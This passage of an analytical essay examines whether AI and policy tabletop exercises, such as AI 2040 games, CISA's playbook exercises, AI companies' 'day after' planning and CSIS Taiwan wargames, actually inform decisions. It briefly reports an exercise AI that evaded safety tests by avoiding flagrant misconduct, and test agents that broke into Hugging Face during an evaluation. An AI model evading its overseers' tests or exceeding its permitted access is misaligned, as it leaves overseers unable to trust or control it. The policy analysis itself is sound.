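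The introduction to *AI 2040* lists tabletop exercises as one influence, along with conversations with experts and officials and experience at OpenAI. Larsen and colleagues call Plan A primarily a recommendation and do not claim that an exercise proved it right, so readers know they are reading advocacy.

Larsen and colleagues describe the scenario as a way of "stress-testing" their policies. They argue that most proposals fall apart when somebody tries to write a detailed, believable story in which they succeed, and that advocates avoid doing this to their own ideas. This is a good argument, and they deserve credit for testing their own ideas first. But the test is less demanding when the people who favour the plan also write the story. In theirs, governments put Plan A into practice successfully, if imperfectly and late, so the story assumes adoption and explores what would happen afterwards.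 An exercise can put more pressure on a plan than an essay can, because human players are harder to control than characters.

One player has described two such exercises. In the first, which resembled Plan A, the US leadership was far more worried about AI, and far more competent, than the player expects in reality. It led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the second, the designers gave those qualities to China instead, and the AIs won easily.

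The player attributes the reversal to bargaining power. The United States has most of the computing power and could probably win a race, so China will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. China has little to offer an American government and a leading company that aren't worried about losing control of AI. Even in the first game, China couldn't get Brazil to back its counterproposal, because Brazil was afraid to oppose Washington.

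The second game suggests that a pause works when the country with the most computing power wants one, a demanding condition that the player doesn't expect the United States to meet. Someone who heard only about the first game might miss this condition and conclude that a pause simply works. The same kind of exercise produced opposite endings, so its format evidently doesn't guarantee either the ending the project recommends or the one it warns against.

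Two games are very few, and they may have differed in more than which government was cautious. The person who plays the AIs draws their goals from a range that includes both harmless and dangerous ones, so luck plays a part. In the second game, the AI sought power within some ethical limits. One of the organisers thought China could have played more boldly and wanted to try again. The second game also began only about nine months before superintelligence, leaving China little time. The other players act as they expect real governments and companies to act, so the results reflect the expectations of people who attend such games. The person who plays the AIs also doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as those in the exercises, where persuasion alone could take the AIs a long way towards control.

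The bargaining argument does not depend on the game, because analysts can estimate each country's computing power and ask what Brazil would stand to lose. The player also took an idea from the second game, in which the American companies' safety tests missed the danger because they looked for flagrant misconduct, which this AI avoided. An AI company could check its own tests for the same weakness. It is unknown whether any company has done so because of an exercise, and there is no public record of a government decision that followed from one of the project's games.

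### An exercise for the animal movement

Other groups have adapted the AI Futures Project's tabletop version of *AI 2027*. Sentient Futures, which works to improve the future for all sentient beings, used its adaptation to test the plans of animal-welfare campaigners. In September 2025, 19 leaders of the movement met in Warsaw and played four rounds in three hours. Sentient Futures' *AGI × Animals Wargame* reports the results and includes the scenario and printed materials so that anyone can run the exercise again.

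The scenario began in January 2029, with China exporting an AI-managed chicken farming system to Africa. The players acted as governments, AI companies, farming businesses, funders, journalists and campaigners. Almost everything the campaigners tried went badly. Their mass campaigns in Africa had little effect on people who wanted cheap protein, and their undercover investigation in China failed. The US government banned cultivated meat in the first round and later took away the tax-exempt status of some organisations. Vegan employees at an AI company went on strike over farming uses of its technology, which worked until the company reached AGI and no longer needed them. By the end, the United States and China were close to a world war, and nobody was paying attention to chicken farming.

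The players disliked this result, which reflected badly on their own work. In Sentient Futures' paraphrase, one said that the usual strategies had "lost all potency", and another that the animal organisations were "woefully underprepared". An exercise meant to legitimate a movement's strategy would usually let its campaigns succeed, but Sentient Futures published a result that many of its allies must have found depressing.

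The result was embarrassing for the players but more welcome to the organisers. Sentient Futures exists partly because it thinks the animal movement should pay more attention to AI, and an exercise in which AI makes the old methods useless supports that view. Because the result may have suited the host, the exercise's design still needs checking.

Parts of the design made failure more likely. Public campaigns take years to work, and one player complained that the game left no time for them to play out. The organisers had adapted an exercise about an arms race between great powers, and every run of their version ended with the United States and China escalating towards war. They say that next time they would force players to spend more of their actions on animals and fewer on the race. The borrowed template may explain much of why animal welfare was sidelined. Nobody has tested whether the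 campaigns would also fail in a slower, calmer scenario.

Sentient Futures admits that its starting scenario is amateur forecasting and says the outcomes are meant as a starting point for exploring strategies. Its recommendations are bolder. It advises the movement to build relationships with AI companies, prepare for sudden donations from newly rich AI workers and appeal to food security. It says that such relationships "proved essential" for funding, but the donations arrived because the players in that game decided that sympathetic employees would become rich and generous. That is an interesting possibility, but a foundation should want better evidence before planning around it.

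Unlike RAND's American games, this exercise probably included many players with real decisions to make about campaigns and money, because Sentient Futures chose them for their potential influence on the movement's direction. One player said that the game had shifted their view of how little time the movement has left. Nobody has published an example of an organisation changing its strategy or budget, or dropping a campaign, afterwards. There were only 19 players, so Sentient Futures could write to each of them to find out whether this happened.

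## AI exercises run by governments and companies

A research group has to find an official willing to act on its exercise, but a government agency or company can run an exercise about its own plans and then change them itself. It is both the sponsor and the decision owner, and it holds all the documents, including the plans from before and after the exercise. If AI exercises inform decisions anywhere, the evidence should be easiest to find in these exercises.

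### CISA and its playbook

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, planned AI exercises well before it held one. Its November 2023 roadmap listed tabletop exercises on AI-enhanced attacks among the ways it would protect AI systems from abuse (CISA, 2023). It proposed to measure progress by counting publications and "engagements" that raise awareness of AI risks, so an exercise would count as a success simply because it took place. The agency acknowledged that effectiveness was hard to measure and said it was working on more specific measures.

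The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), CISA's partnership with private companies, was responsible for the exercises. CISA's *2024 JCDC Priorities* commits the partnership to finishing a national plan for major cyber incidents that year. For AI, it sets only a general goal of making threats to critical infrastructure less likely and less harmful, and it mentions no exercise or playbook.

On 13 June 2024, more than 50 people from government and 15 companies spent four hours on CISA's first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity at a Microsoft building in Reston, Virginia. The three-part scenario involved a cybersecurity incident in an AI-enabled system. CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* names OpenAI, Microsoft, IBM and Palantir among the companies. Cyber agencies from Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand watched.

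CISA's press release, published the day after the first exercise, describes the exercise as supporting an "AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook", due by the end of the year, and announces a second exercise. CISA had therefore already decided to write the playbook, so the first exercise can't have informed that decision.

The same press release includes statements from ten company representatives. Before CISA had published the playbook, the head of Cranium said it would ensure that everyone was "prepared and resilient", and a security specialist at Cisco called it well needed. Four of the ten worked for firms whose main business is securing AI systems, and such firms benefit if customers see AI incidents as a separate problem that needs its own tools.

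The second exercise, later in 2024, was a better test because it could expose specific faults in the playbook. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure tried out a draft. If a power company's staff couldn't work out from the draft whom to call, for example, the drafters would know what to fix. Cisco's *Advancing AI Security and Contributing to CISA's JCDC AI Efforts* credits the exercise with making the playbook practical, but Cisco took part and had reason to think well of the result.

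CISA published the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. It guides companies on voluntarily sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and explains what CISA may do with that information. CISA's director, Jen Easterly, said in the announcement that about 150 specialists in the two exercises had shaped the playbook.

### What the exercises changed

The contents of the playbook do better on the documentary test than the decision to write it. The record includes a dated plan, a dated result and a statement by CISA's head, Easterly, that connects the result to the exercises. But her statement doesn't name a lesson, and CISA's page on the exercises offers the first scenario for download without the draft or a list of changes, so an outsider can't trace any sentence in the playbook to something that happened in an exercise.

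Outsiders can see that the playbook's title changed between June 2024 and January 2025, with "Cybersecurity" replacing "Security Incident". The published version covers vulnerabilities as well as incidents, so CISA may have widened its scope after participants pointed out that companies need to report weaknesses before anyone exploits them. Alternatively, a lawyer may have preferred the new title. Reading CISA's draft would probably show which explanation is right.

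The most useful public account of the first exercise is *Thoughts*, a short post by josephtlucas, who writes as a participant. The post praises CISA for running the exercise well but argues that its question, how government and industry can share information, was too broad. It skipped what information each organisation lacks and why others withhold it. The companies in such a group can be one another's customers, suppliers and competitors, and they may trust the justice department less than the defence department. They may already have enough channels and stay silent because the risks of sharing seem to outweigh the benefits.

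The post also questions whether an AI security incident differs much from an ordinary one. The writer's first impression was that existing procedures in fields such as finance and healthcare could adapt. If that is right, CISA might have done better to add a few pages to an existing plan, or to ask Congress for stronger legal protection for companies that share information. The exercise could have produced evidence for either option, but CISA had already set a publication date for the playbook, so participants were more likely to improve it than to stop it. The part explaining what CISA may do with shared information could be a response to the worry about risk, but no public evidence confirms this.

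Some of the benefits were more modest and easier to believe. Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* reports that, according to JCDC's associate director Clayton Romans, the exercise helped CISA learn whom to contact at each company in an AI incident, and helped the companies learn whom to contact in government. Either side could check this improvement in coordination by calling the contacts.

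The exercises probably informed the playbook's contents in small ways, much as Cygnus informed the draft of a pandemic law. They did little to legitimize the playbook, since CISA didn't claim that they had proved the need for one and nobody has to follow it. But Easterly's figure of 150 specialists makes the contents look expert-backed, and a reader can't tell how many of the specialists thought information sharing was the right subject.

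### Regulators and legislators

Financial regulators turned to AI exercises in the autumn of 2026. On 13 October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported, citing six people familiar with the matter, that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks. Two days later, G7 finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok. Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, then announced that the group would hold joint exercises.

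The G7 wants to see how the financial system would cope with AI-driven cyberattacks, according to the Swedish report *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* (Colliander, 2026). The report adds that Sweden's own regulator had already begun a closer review of banks and insurers. *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (EconoTimes, 2026) says that officials gave no date for the exercises.

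These regulators were already worried about AI's threat to banks before they planned the exercises, so the exercises can't be what convinced them. They could still inform narrower decisions, such as which authority speaks to the markets first when banks in three countries go offline together. Sellers (2026) points out in *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* that the planned scenarios look much like the cyber catastrophes that insurers have spent years modelling. The G7 could therefore compare the severity of its scenario with estimates from people who lose money when they are wrong, which most organisers of AI exercises can't do. It would still have to work out how much AI changes those estimates.

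On 21 October the Bank of England was still considering whether to test the financial sector against AI, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). By late November it had decided to include threats from the most advanced AI in its 2027 test of how banks would withstand serious disruption, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The article also reports preparations for a separate exercise on how financial authorities would coordinate during several cyber incidents at once.

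The Bank of England's stress test has a better chance of informing a decision than most AI exercises. If the Bank sets beforehand how long an interruption to payments it will accept, a bank can clearly fail the test. The Bank of England also supervises the banks, so it can require changes afterwards. To show that the test mattered, it would need to publish the standard before the test and a summary of the required changes afterwards. It could do this without naming any bank.

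Members of the US House of Representatives, where a committee had played out a war over Taiwan in 2023, held another Taiwan exercise in July 2026. They had to respond to simulated Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure in which the attackers used AI, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*. Legislators are unusually well suited to the documentary test because they vote in public and put their names to bills. If a member opposed money for cyber defence in June and proposed it in September, citing the exercise, that would be better evidence that the exercise informed a decision than members' statements about how sobering it was. Colleagues who didn't play would make a natural comparison group.

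### AI companies plan for a revolt

Senior executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies have been privately gaming out a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe, according to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), published by Axios on 9 October. The executives expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack, that cuts people off from financial services, the internet or even power and water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months.

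The companies look for worst cases in their planning, but Curi reports that they focus mainly on "racing to educate members of Congress". The executives know that regulation can't pass now, and they want to influence the laws that Washington will turn to after the first catastrophe. They assume that Democrats, strengthened by the November elections, will try to shut AI down quickly and will struggle, because the economy depends heavily on building AI infrastructure and anyone can already download capable models that no government can recall. The proposals they might face include a ban on superintelligence, a pause in advanced development and a compulsory "kill switch", which has support in both parties.

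An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company's teams hold preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios, which "are not treated as inevitable." Anthropic declined to comment.

In its statement, OpenAI addresses Curi's point that these companies differ from others that plan for disasters because many of their leaders think a major incident is bound to happen. It doesn't address Curi's other point, that the planning is mostly about Congress. The statement also doesn't make clear what kind of exercise OpenAI holds. Teams that "discuss and work through" scenarios may be doing a tabletop exercise, with roles and a facilitator, or may be having a meeting about contingencies. Curi doesn't give the number of sessions, describe any scenario in detail or list the players, so "gaming out" may be a journalist's phrase for ordinary strategy work.

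According to Curi, companies rehearse in private and lobby as companies usually do. She doesn't report that they show Congress the results of any exercise, so this is advocacy. It would become legitimation only if they used the exercises as evidence in their briefings, for example by telling members of Congress that the exercises had shown a shutdown of AI to be unworkable. The companies would have chosen the disaster, the politicians' reaction and the obstacles, so the shutdown could hardly have succeeded.

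Some of this education may be useful. Congress could easily write a bad law in the week after a blackout, and members who learned beforehand what a kill switch can and can't do might write a better one. But they would have learned it from the companies whose systems the switch would turn off. Curi mentions that experts outside the companies have also questioned whether anyone could turn off all AI systems, so this lesson doesn't depend on the companies' claims, though others might.

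An exercise could also inform the companies' own decisions, such as whether to delay a model or how tightly to isolate AI agents during testing. Planning that begins after the catastrophe helps little with either. An AI company that added RAND's old "Day Before" step, on prevention, and carried it out honestly would sometimes conclude that it should have released a model later or not at all.

Some companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards they apply to their most capable models. If a framework promised drills, that would show only that the company intended to hold them. For a drill to pass the documentary test, the company would have to say what it found and which release, safeguard or procedure changed as a result. A sceptic would look first for changes that can be expensive, such as a postponed release, because a minor change like a new phone list costs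 almost nothing.

### Lawson's criticism

Five days after the Axios story, Lawson called such exercises a sophisticated form of content marketing aimed at Congress. Companies publish reports on security threats, or evaluations of their own products, partly to advertise themselves, and he thinks "day after" exercises serve the same purpose. In his view, they are useful fictions that appeal to fear to bring about a policy that benefits whoever tells the story.

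Lawson also argues that the story is old. RAND took the name of its exercises from *The Day After*, the 1983 television film that left Reagan depressed. A long series of cyber-disaster exercises and dramas followed, including Cyber ShockWave and American Blackout. Lawson finds the same elements in all of them: catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, and Washington will act only after the disaster unless fear of the scenario makes it act sooner.

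Lawson's best evidence is RAND's mid-1990s scenario of devastating Iranian cyberattacks. In 2026 the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson observes that cyberattacks have so far been the least effective of Iran's responses. RAND deliberately set the threats at the high end and offered no forecast, so the war doesn't refute the exercise, but it does count against the people Lawson is criticising, who used the exercise as evidence that such attacks were likely.

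Thirty years without a cyber catastrophe is a reason to doubt the next prediction of one, but a weaker reason if AI has made attacks much cheaper, and there are signs that it has. In October 2026, researchers found major vulnerabilities in a programming language that runs millions of websites. *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* (Mills, 2026) describes this as one of the most important security discoveries yet made with AI. Lawson's list also mixes different things, including American Blackout, a television drama, and Eligible Receiver, a 1997 Pentagon exercise in which government hackers attacked real military networks and the defenders could have kept them out.

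The charge of marketing fits the companies less well than the charge of repetition. Marketing needs an audience, and the companies had kept their planning private until Axios reported it. A scenario in which an AI company's own product turns off the water would also be poor advertising. Lawson would presumably reply that the companies are promoting a policy, and Curi's account of executives hoping to shape future laws supports him. But executives who feared that Congress would close their companies would plan in much the same way. What they tell members of Congress would show which motive matters more, but neither Lawson nor Axios has published any of it so far.

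### Prudence and real break-ins

The usual reply to Lawson is that companies would be reckless not to rehearse. Mills reports that the largest American banks are also planning for the day after an AI catastrophe, and adds that firms running critical infrastructure must plan for scenarios and that avoiding it "would be malpractice". In *Train as you fight* (2026), a CyberScoop commentary, Ian West and Keith Gologorsky make the same case for governments. They argue that checklists and response plans aren't enough, and that agencies need realistic, military-style exercises to find their blind spots before an attack exposes them.

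Lawson agrees with much of this. He quotes Eisenhower's remark that plans are useless but planning is indispensable, and says that not all exercises are people telling one another ghost stories. So the two sides differ mainly over what the companies are rehearsing. Mills writes that banks are preparing for disruption to their operations, while AI companies are anticipating a political backlash. A bank that practises protecting accounts and keeping its services running also benefits its customers, whereas an AI company that practises handling an angry Congress may benefit only itself. The argument that such exercises are prudent applies to what the banks do, and to AI companies to the extent that they also rehearse stopping an attack, warning the victims and restoring what broke.

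The second reply is that the danger is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mills describes a swarm of agents and says the hack set off a security crisis across the industry. Players can no longer reasonably reject a scenario in which test agents escape and attack another company, as they could have before that summer.

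The break-in supports only the beginning of the companies' scenario, since it didn't cut off anybody's power or water. But executives have some evidence for expecting a fierce political reaction to something much worse. In October, Axios reported that AI agents were getting into bank accounts, mostly because customers had given them their passwords, and sometimes seemed to act without instructions. The banks said they had seen no rogue agents and no hack affecting customers' money. Even so, according to Mills, the story prompted calls for regulation from politicians as far apart as Bernie Sanders and Ron DeSantis.

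Real incidents also make it harder to tell what effect an exercise had. If an AI company isolated its test agents more strictly in the autumn of 2026, the July break-in would explain the change at least as well as any exercise. JPMorgan has taken steps to block AI agents from customers' accounts, but the activity that banks were already seeing is enough to explain this. Dark Winter has the same problem, because the anthrax letters came between the game and the vaccination plan.

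The break-in gave CISA a chance to learn whether the playbook works in a real incident, which neither of its exercises could show. OpenAI had taken part in the first exercise, and two years later its own agents attacked Hugging Face. If either company used the playbook to alert CISA, a record of what they shared and how long it took would be the best available evidence of whether it works. If neither company thought to use it, CISA would want to know why, and the lapse would support the participant who doubted that companies lacked channels for sharing information.

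### Where secrecy prevents a verdict

Organisers have good reasons to keep some of this private. A bank's or an AI company's emergency plan reveals weaknesses that attackers could exploit. If a company writes down a scenario and then fails to prevent it, the record could be used against it in a lawsuit. Players also speak more freely when they don't expect to be quoted in the press. Because of this secrecy, outsiders can't tell whether the companies' exercises have informed any decision, so Lawson can't show that they haven't.

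| Exercise | Decision at stake | Outcome | Record that would help most |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, 2024 | Whether to write an AI playbook | Not informed, since CISA had already decided | The June 2024 press release is enough |
| CISA, 2024 | What the playbook should contain | Probably informed in small ways | The draft that the second exercise tested |
| AI companies, 2026 | Their own releases, safeguards and emergency plans | Undecidable | Dated plans from before and after an exercise |
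| AI companies, 2026 | What Congress should do after a catastrophe | Undecidable | The briefings they give to members |
| Banks, 2026 | How to keep operating during an attack | Undecidable | Their supervisors' files |

The chances of seeing these records vary widely. CISA is a federal agency, so researchers can request its draft under the freedom of information law that led to the release of the Crimson Contagion report. Banks must show their plans to supervisors, who can judge them even if the public can't. Nobody has a similar right to an AI company's exercise notes. American lobbyists must file regular reports on the subjects they raise with Congress, but a filing that lists "artificial intelligence" doesn't show whether a scenario came up.

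The extent of federal planning for an AI crisis is also unclear, according to Mills. The government may have done little, or it may have classified what it has done. The distinction matters for the companies' scenario because executives have more reason to prepare laws in advance if they expect Washington to improvise after a catastrophe.

The members of Congress whom the companies are trying to educate are better placed than anyone else to find out more about the companies' exercises. They can ask an executive whether the company has held an exercise on the subject, what it changed afterwards and whether any of the players argued for a shutdown. The executive could answer all three questions without revealing weaknesses in the company's defences.

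## Design features that separate inquiry from legitimation

Legislators who question a company about its exercises can learn only what the organisers recorded. The value of that record depends mostly on choices the organisers made before anyone played, and outsiders can rarely see those choices in AI exercises. They are easier to see in a series of military games on a different subject.

### The CSIS Taiwan games

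In 2022 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, played out a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham (2023), in *The First Battle of the Next War*, set the war in 2026 and asked whether China would succeed, which conditions mattered most and how heavy the losses would be. They wanted a public analysis because the Pentagon keeps its own Taiwan games secret. Results leak without the assumptions behind them, and many seem to support programmes that the agency running the game already favoured.

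Each turn represented three and a half days, and the players moved squadrons, ship groups and battalions on maps. Written rules and dice settled most of the fighting. The designers based the rules on past wars and weapons tests. For example, when China fires supersonic missiles at American ships, 15% fail to launch or malfunction. The ships fire two interceptors at each remaining missile, and each interceptor has a 70% chance of hitting, so at least one hits 91% of the time. Jamming and last-ditch defences stop 70% of the missiles that get through, and 10% of the rest miss.

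The team played its most likely set of assumptions three times. China lost decisively twice, and the third run ended in a stalemate that was going against it. Most of the other runs used assumptions that favoured China, and these produced a few decisive Chinese defeats and many stalemates. China conquered the whole island in ten weeks when Taiwan fought alone. Cancian and colleagues concluded that an invasion would probably fail if Taiwan resisted and the United States joined within days, could use its bases in Japan and had enough long-range anti-ship missiles. Even then, the United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and hundreds of aircraft.

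### Before play

If a sponsor has to name a decision owner whose decision is still open, it can't pick a question that somebody has already settled. CISA had announced its playbook before its first exercise, and RAND's American games had no particular decision owner. Neither did the CSIS games, which Cancian and colleagues wrote up for the public debate, so nobody can say whose plan a different result would have changed. The requirement is hard on the official, who has to admit in writing that she is undecided and may look foolish if she then ignores the result.

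The sponsor should also write down beforehand which results would count against its view. Otherwise it can read any outcome as support. If the agencies in the theft game cope badly, the sponsor can say the country needs an emergency-response office, and if they cope well, it can say that somebody improvised the office's job. Epstein (*Thumb on the scale*, 2026) wrote down his predictions before testing AI referees, scored each one afterwards and reported that he had not foreseen one of his main results. A list like this takes an hour to write. It can make analysts overlook surprises, so they need a separate place to record those.

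Epstein also recommends that tests of AI systems show before any run that "the other path is reachable". In a tabletop exercise, that would mean playing the script through to the ending the sponsor least wants. The CSIS team did something similar late in its project. China had failed to win outright even under pessimistic assumptions, so the team designed a run called "Ragnarok" to find out what would overturn its main conclusion. China won when Japan stayed neutral and American bombers couldn't operate effectively. A reader who expects Japan to stay neutral therefore knows that the conclusion is much weaker.

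A sponsor that can't overrule the designer will find it harder to change a game that starts to go against it. In Millennium Challenge 2002, according to War on the Rocks, the staff whose concepts were being tested oversaw both teams and the control team, so they could overrule results that made the concepts look bad. The CSIS games had a grant from the Smith Richardson Foundation, and reviewers inside and outside CSIS commented on the report. But the designers also scored the outcomes and sometimes played the last few turns themselves after the outside players had finished. Independence costs money, and an outside designer takes longer to understand the problem.

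### During play

The control team can't script the ending if the opposing team is free to win, even when the odds are uneven. Commercial wargames usually give both sides a path to victory because players don't enjoy a hopeless game, and Cancian and colleagues decided against using a commercial game partly for that reason. The teams playing China in their wargame chose where to land, and in 21 of the 24 runs they chose the south, where the defences were lighter.

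The drawback of letting the opponent play freely is that the opponent can end an event on the first morning. That was awkward in Millennium Challenge, where live troops were waiting to land. One of the rules in War on the Rocks, never to mix a seminar wargame, an experiment and a live exercise, would have avoided the problem.

Players also need options that the sponsor dislikes, or the scenario may leave them only one sensible answer. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had no budget, so they never had to choose between the capabilities they asked for. The CSIS teams could decide whether to bomb mainland China in all but three of the pessimistic runs. American players attacked Chinese air bases in half of the pessimistic runs and destroyed between 66 and 748 aircraft.

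Cancian and colleagues advise the United States not to plan on striking the Chinese mainland, because a president might refuse permission for fear of nuclear escalation. A column in The Hill objects that China might escalate, or threaten to, if it thought Americans were unwilling to bear the consequences. The published results don't settle this argument, but they show that the advice rests on a political judgement, not on how the strikes performed in the game. Adding an option to a game takes preparation time and usually more runs.

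Publishing a wargame's rules lets outsiders check how it decides outcomes. Cancian and colleagues report that 27% of missiles hit in past attacks on alert, defended warships, but under their main rules only 7.4% of supersonic missiles do. The gap doesn't suggest that they tilted the rules toward their conclusion. China had far more ships exposed, so a higher rate would have hurt China more and strengthened that conclusion. The team also played runs in which a quarter of the missiles hit.

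The openness has limits. One team member has a security clearance, so some of the models must stay private until a security review. The authors also write in one place that the rules stayed the same from the first run to the last, and in another that they changed slightly. Readers would need dated copies of the rules to tell whether the changes mattered.

Inspection matters more when a judge has discretion. Epstein took 378 player actions from nine games of an exercise about the Hugging Face break-in and had AI judges rule on them again, keeping the original dice rolls. Running the same judge a second time changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when it could only adjust a difficulty set by the rulebook, and 14% to 16% when it set the difficulty itself.

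A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but because the changes went in both directions, the number of successful actions rose by only eight. Checking only the success rate would have missed most of the changes. One of the exercise's published findings rested on 15 rulings. Epstein therefore wants organisers of AI evaluations to publish a short statement on how the judging worked, and a similar paragraph would suit an after-action report. His test measures consistency, and a consistent judge can still be wrong. Detailed rules also take a long time to write and work poorly for moves that nobody expected.

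Running a wargame several times with different assumptions makes readers less likely to be misled by one lucky result. In one CSIS run, the Chinese player tried to defend the mainland coast while invading and lost the whole invasion fleet in one turn. Someone who saw only that run might have concluded that Taiwan was easy to defend. But the team could not test every combination of its 25 uncertain assumptions, since even two values for each would give about 33.5 million combinations. Most runs therefore changed several assumptions at once, so the team's chart of how much each one matters depends partly on its own judgement.

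### After play

A sponsor can't pick its favourite runs if the report has to include them all. According to Army Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* (2022), in August 2022 CSIS was preparing a report on 22 runs. The published report covers 24, so the total didn't shrink. But an appendix lists each run's assumptions without its outcome, and the totals in the text are inconsistent. Cancian and colleagues count 19 pessimistic runs in one paragraph and 18 in another, and they report 13 stalemates although their breakdown adds up to 12. This is probably carelessness. A table with one row per run would have prevented it, though it would also have given failed trial runs the same prominence as successful ones.

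Recording dissent keeps a report from presenting a disagreement as a consensus. According to a footnote in the CSIS report, the team was divided on whether China could destroy Taiwan's underground aircraft shelters and eventually decided the shelters would probably survive. A reader who disagrees knows which assumption to change. Players may hold back objections if they expect to be named, so it's better to identify them by role or experience.

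Organisers who survey players' views before and after an exercise can't present opinions the players already held as lessons from the exercise. The House committee that played a Taiwan game in 2023 left no record of its members' views before and after. The survey takes only one page of questions, but on its own it measures only how far the exercise persuaded the players.

Checking some months after an exercise whether it influenced any decisions lets organisers find out what effect it had and keeps them from claiming influence they didn't have. Britain would have learned much sooner that it was not acting on Exercise Cygnus if somebody had been required to check. The check takes staff time after the project's funding has run out, and it may show that the exercise changed nothing.

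### What critics said about the CSIS games

In August 2022, an opinion piece in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused retired Marine wargamers and CSIS staff of promoting the games "just to market a flawed doctrine", which is a charge of legitimation. The published report is a fairly good answer to that charge, because its authors recommend capping the number of Marine units designed to counter China. They say these units have some value but political and operational difficulties limit it.

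The more serious criticism is that military games should not be used to answer political questions. Heath (2023), a RAND researcher, made this argument in *Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan*, four days before the games were published. He argues that designers of military games borrow assumptions from peacetime. In those he criticizes, China and the United States fight only over Taiwan, few other countries are involved and Japan does little. Past wars between great powers had several causes, drew in other countries and lasted longer than military experts expected.

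The CSIS team had partly allowed for this. It varied Japan's role across runs, from neutrality to fighting on the first day, and acknowledged that the war might drag on for months or years. But it also wrote in the report's summary that the United States must "strengthen deterrence immediately". Every run began after China had decided to invade, so no run could show what would have deterred it. The recommendation depends on a separate argument that China won't attack if it doubts it can win.

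The Stimson Center's *Is a Chinese Invasion of Taiwan the Most Likely Scenario?* (2023) raises the possibility that China would prefer pressure short of war, up to a blockade. CSIS has since studied a blockade, and Mark Cancian said at an event about that study, *Report Launch*, that the team had run a blockade game 26 times. For *Wargaming Nuclear Deterrence and Its Failures in a U.S.–China Conflict over Taiwan*, Cancian and Heginbotham added nuclear weapons to CSIS's original invasion game and ran it 15 times. The pressure to use them was greatest when China's invasion was close to defeat, an outcome that CSIS's 2023 report on the original game counts as a success. That report left out the nuclear danger. The team deserves credit for publishing the later finding, which is a good reason not to treat even the original game's 24 runs as conclusive.

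### Which features reveal the most

A design feature reveals more about a sponsor if outsiders can check it and a sponsor who has already decided would rather avoid it. The table lists the features from most to least revealing by these criteria. The order is a judgement, since nobody has measured how revealing each feature is.

| Feature | Can an outsider check it? | How a sponsor could imitate it | Would a settled sponsor refuse? |
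|---|---|---|---|
| Written list of unwelcome results | Yes, if somebody else holds a dated copy | List results that can't happen | Usually |
| Options the sponsor dislikes | Yes, from the players' materials | Include a feeble version | Usually |
| Every run reported | Partly, by asking players | Call the bad runs "tests" | Often |
| Opponents free to win | Partly, from opponents' accounts | Promise it, then intervene | Often |
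| Key assumptions varied | Yes | Vary the harmless ones | Often |
| Rules and rulings open | Yes | Publish rules but not exceptions | Sometimes |
| Protected designer | Partly, from the contract | Hire a friend | Sometimes |
| Check months later | Yes, if it cites documents | Collect testimonials | Sometimes |
| Open decision with a named owner | Partly | Name an official who already agrees | Rarely |
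| Dissent recorded | Partly | Print one mild objection | Rarely |
| Views before and after | Yes | No need, since a shift looks good | Almost never |

The written list comes first because it costs almost nothing, so a sponsor who refuses it can't cite the budget as the reason. The survey of players comes last because, although it is easy to check, a sponsor who only wants to persuade people would also welcome it.

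Adding these features up into a score would be a mistake. If the scenario makes it impossible for the existing agencies to cope, the theft game can have every other feature in the table and still provide no evidence on whether those agencies need replacing.

### Redesigning the theft exercise

The policy institute could still run its forty-player exercise on the theft of an AI model in a way that might lead the official to turn down the office, but doing so would take six steps.

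1. The official writes a dated note saying that she is undecided but leans against the office, and that the main alternative is the two-page agreement among existing agencies.
2. The institute pays a university team in full before design begins. It gives up any right to change the scenario or hold back the report.
3. The team asks the agencies who can order a cloud provider to shut down the thieves' computers, and puts the answers in the players' folders. A sceptic from one of the agencies helps write the scenario.
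4. The team draws lots to divide the players into eight groups of five. Four groups have the new office and four have the agreement. The office has the problems of a real first year, including unfilled jobs and an out-of-date phone list.
5. Every group faces a severe theft in the morning and a milder one in the afternoon. Members of the university team play the thieves and may move the stolen model abroad. Dice and a published table decide whether a shutdown works, and an umpire who departs from the table writes down why. Each story lasts thirty days, long enough for lawsuits to arrive and for hospitals to complain that somebody disconnected them by mistake.
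6. Before play, the official and the team agree on what they will measure, which is how long the thieves keep access and how many innocent customers lose service. They also sign a list of possible results and what she will do about each.

| Result | The official's decision |
|---|---|
| Groups with the agreement stop the thieves about as fast as groups with the office | Adopt the agreement and reject the office |
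| Groups with the office are faster but cut off many more innocent customers | Reject the office as proposed |
| Groups with the office do better only in the severe theft | Reject it, unless security agencies expect thefts of that kind |
| Groups with the same arrangement differ from one another as much as the two arrangements do | Keep her present view, which is no |
| Groups with the office are clearly faster in both thefts, with no more mistakes | Fund the office |

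What matters is how much more likely the last result is when the office really would help than when it wouldn't. The number of rows doesn't matter, although the institute may complain that four of the five end in "no."

The official still has to ask people who study intrusions how likely a theft is. If they think a serious theft is very unlikely, she might turn down an office that had won every game.

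### Objections

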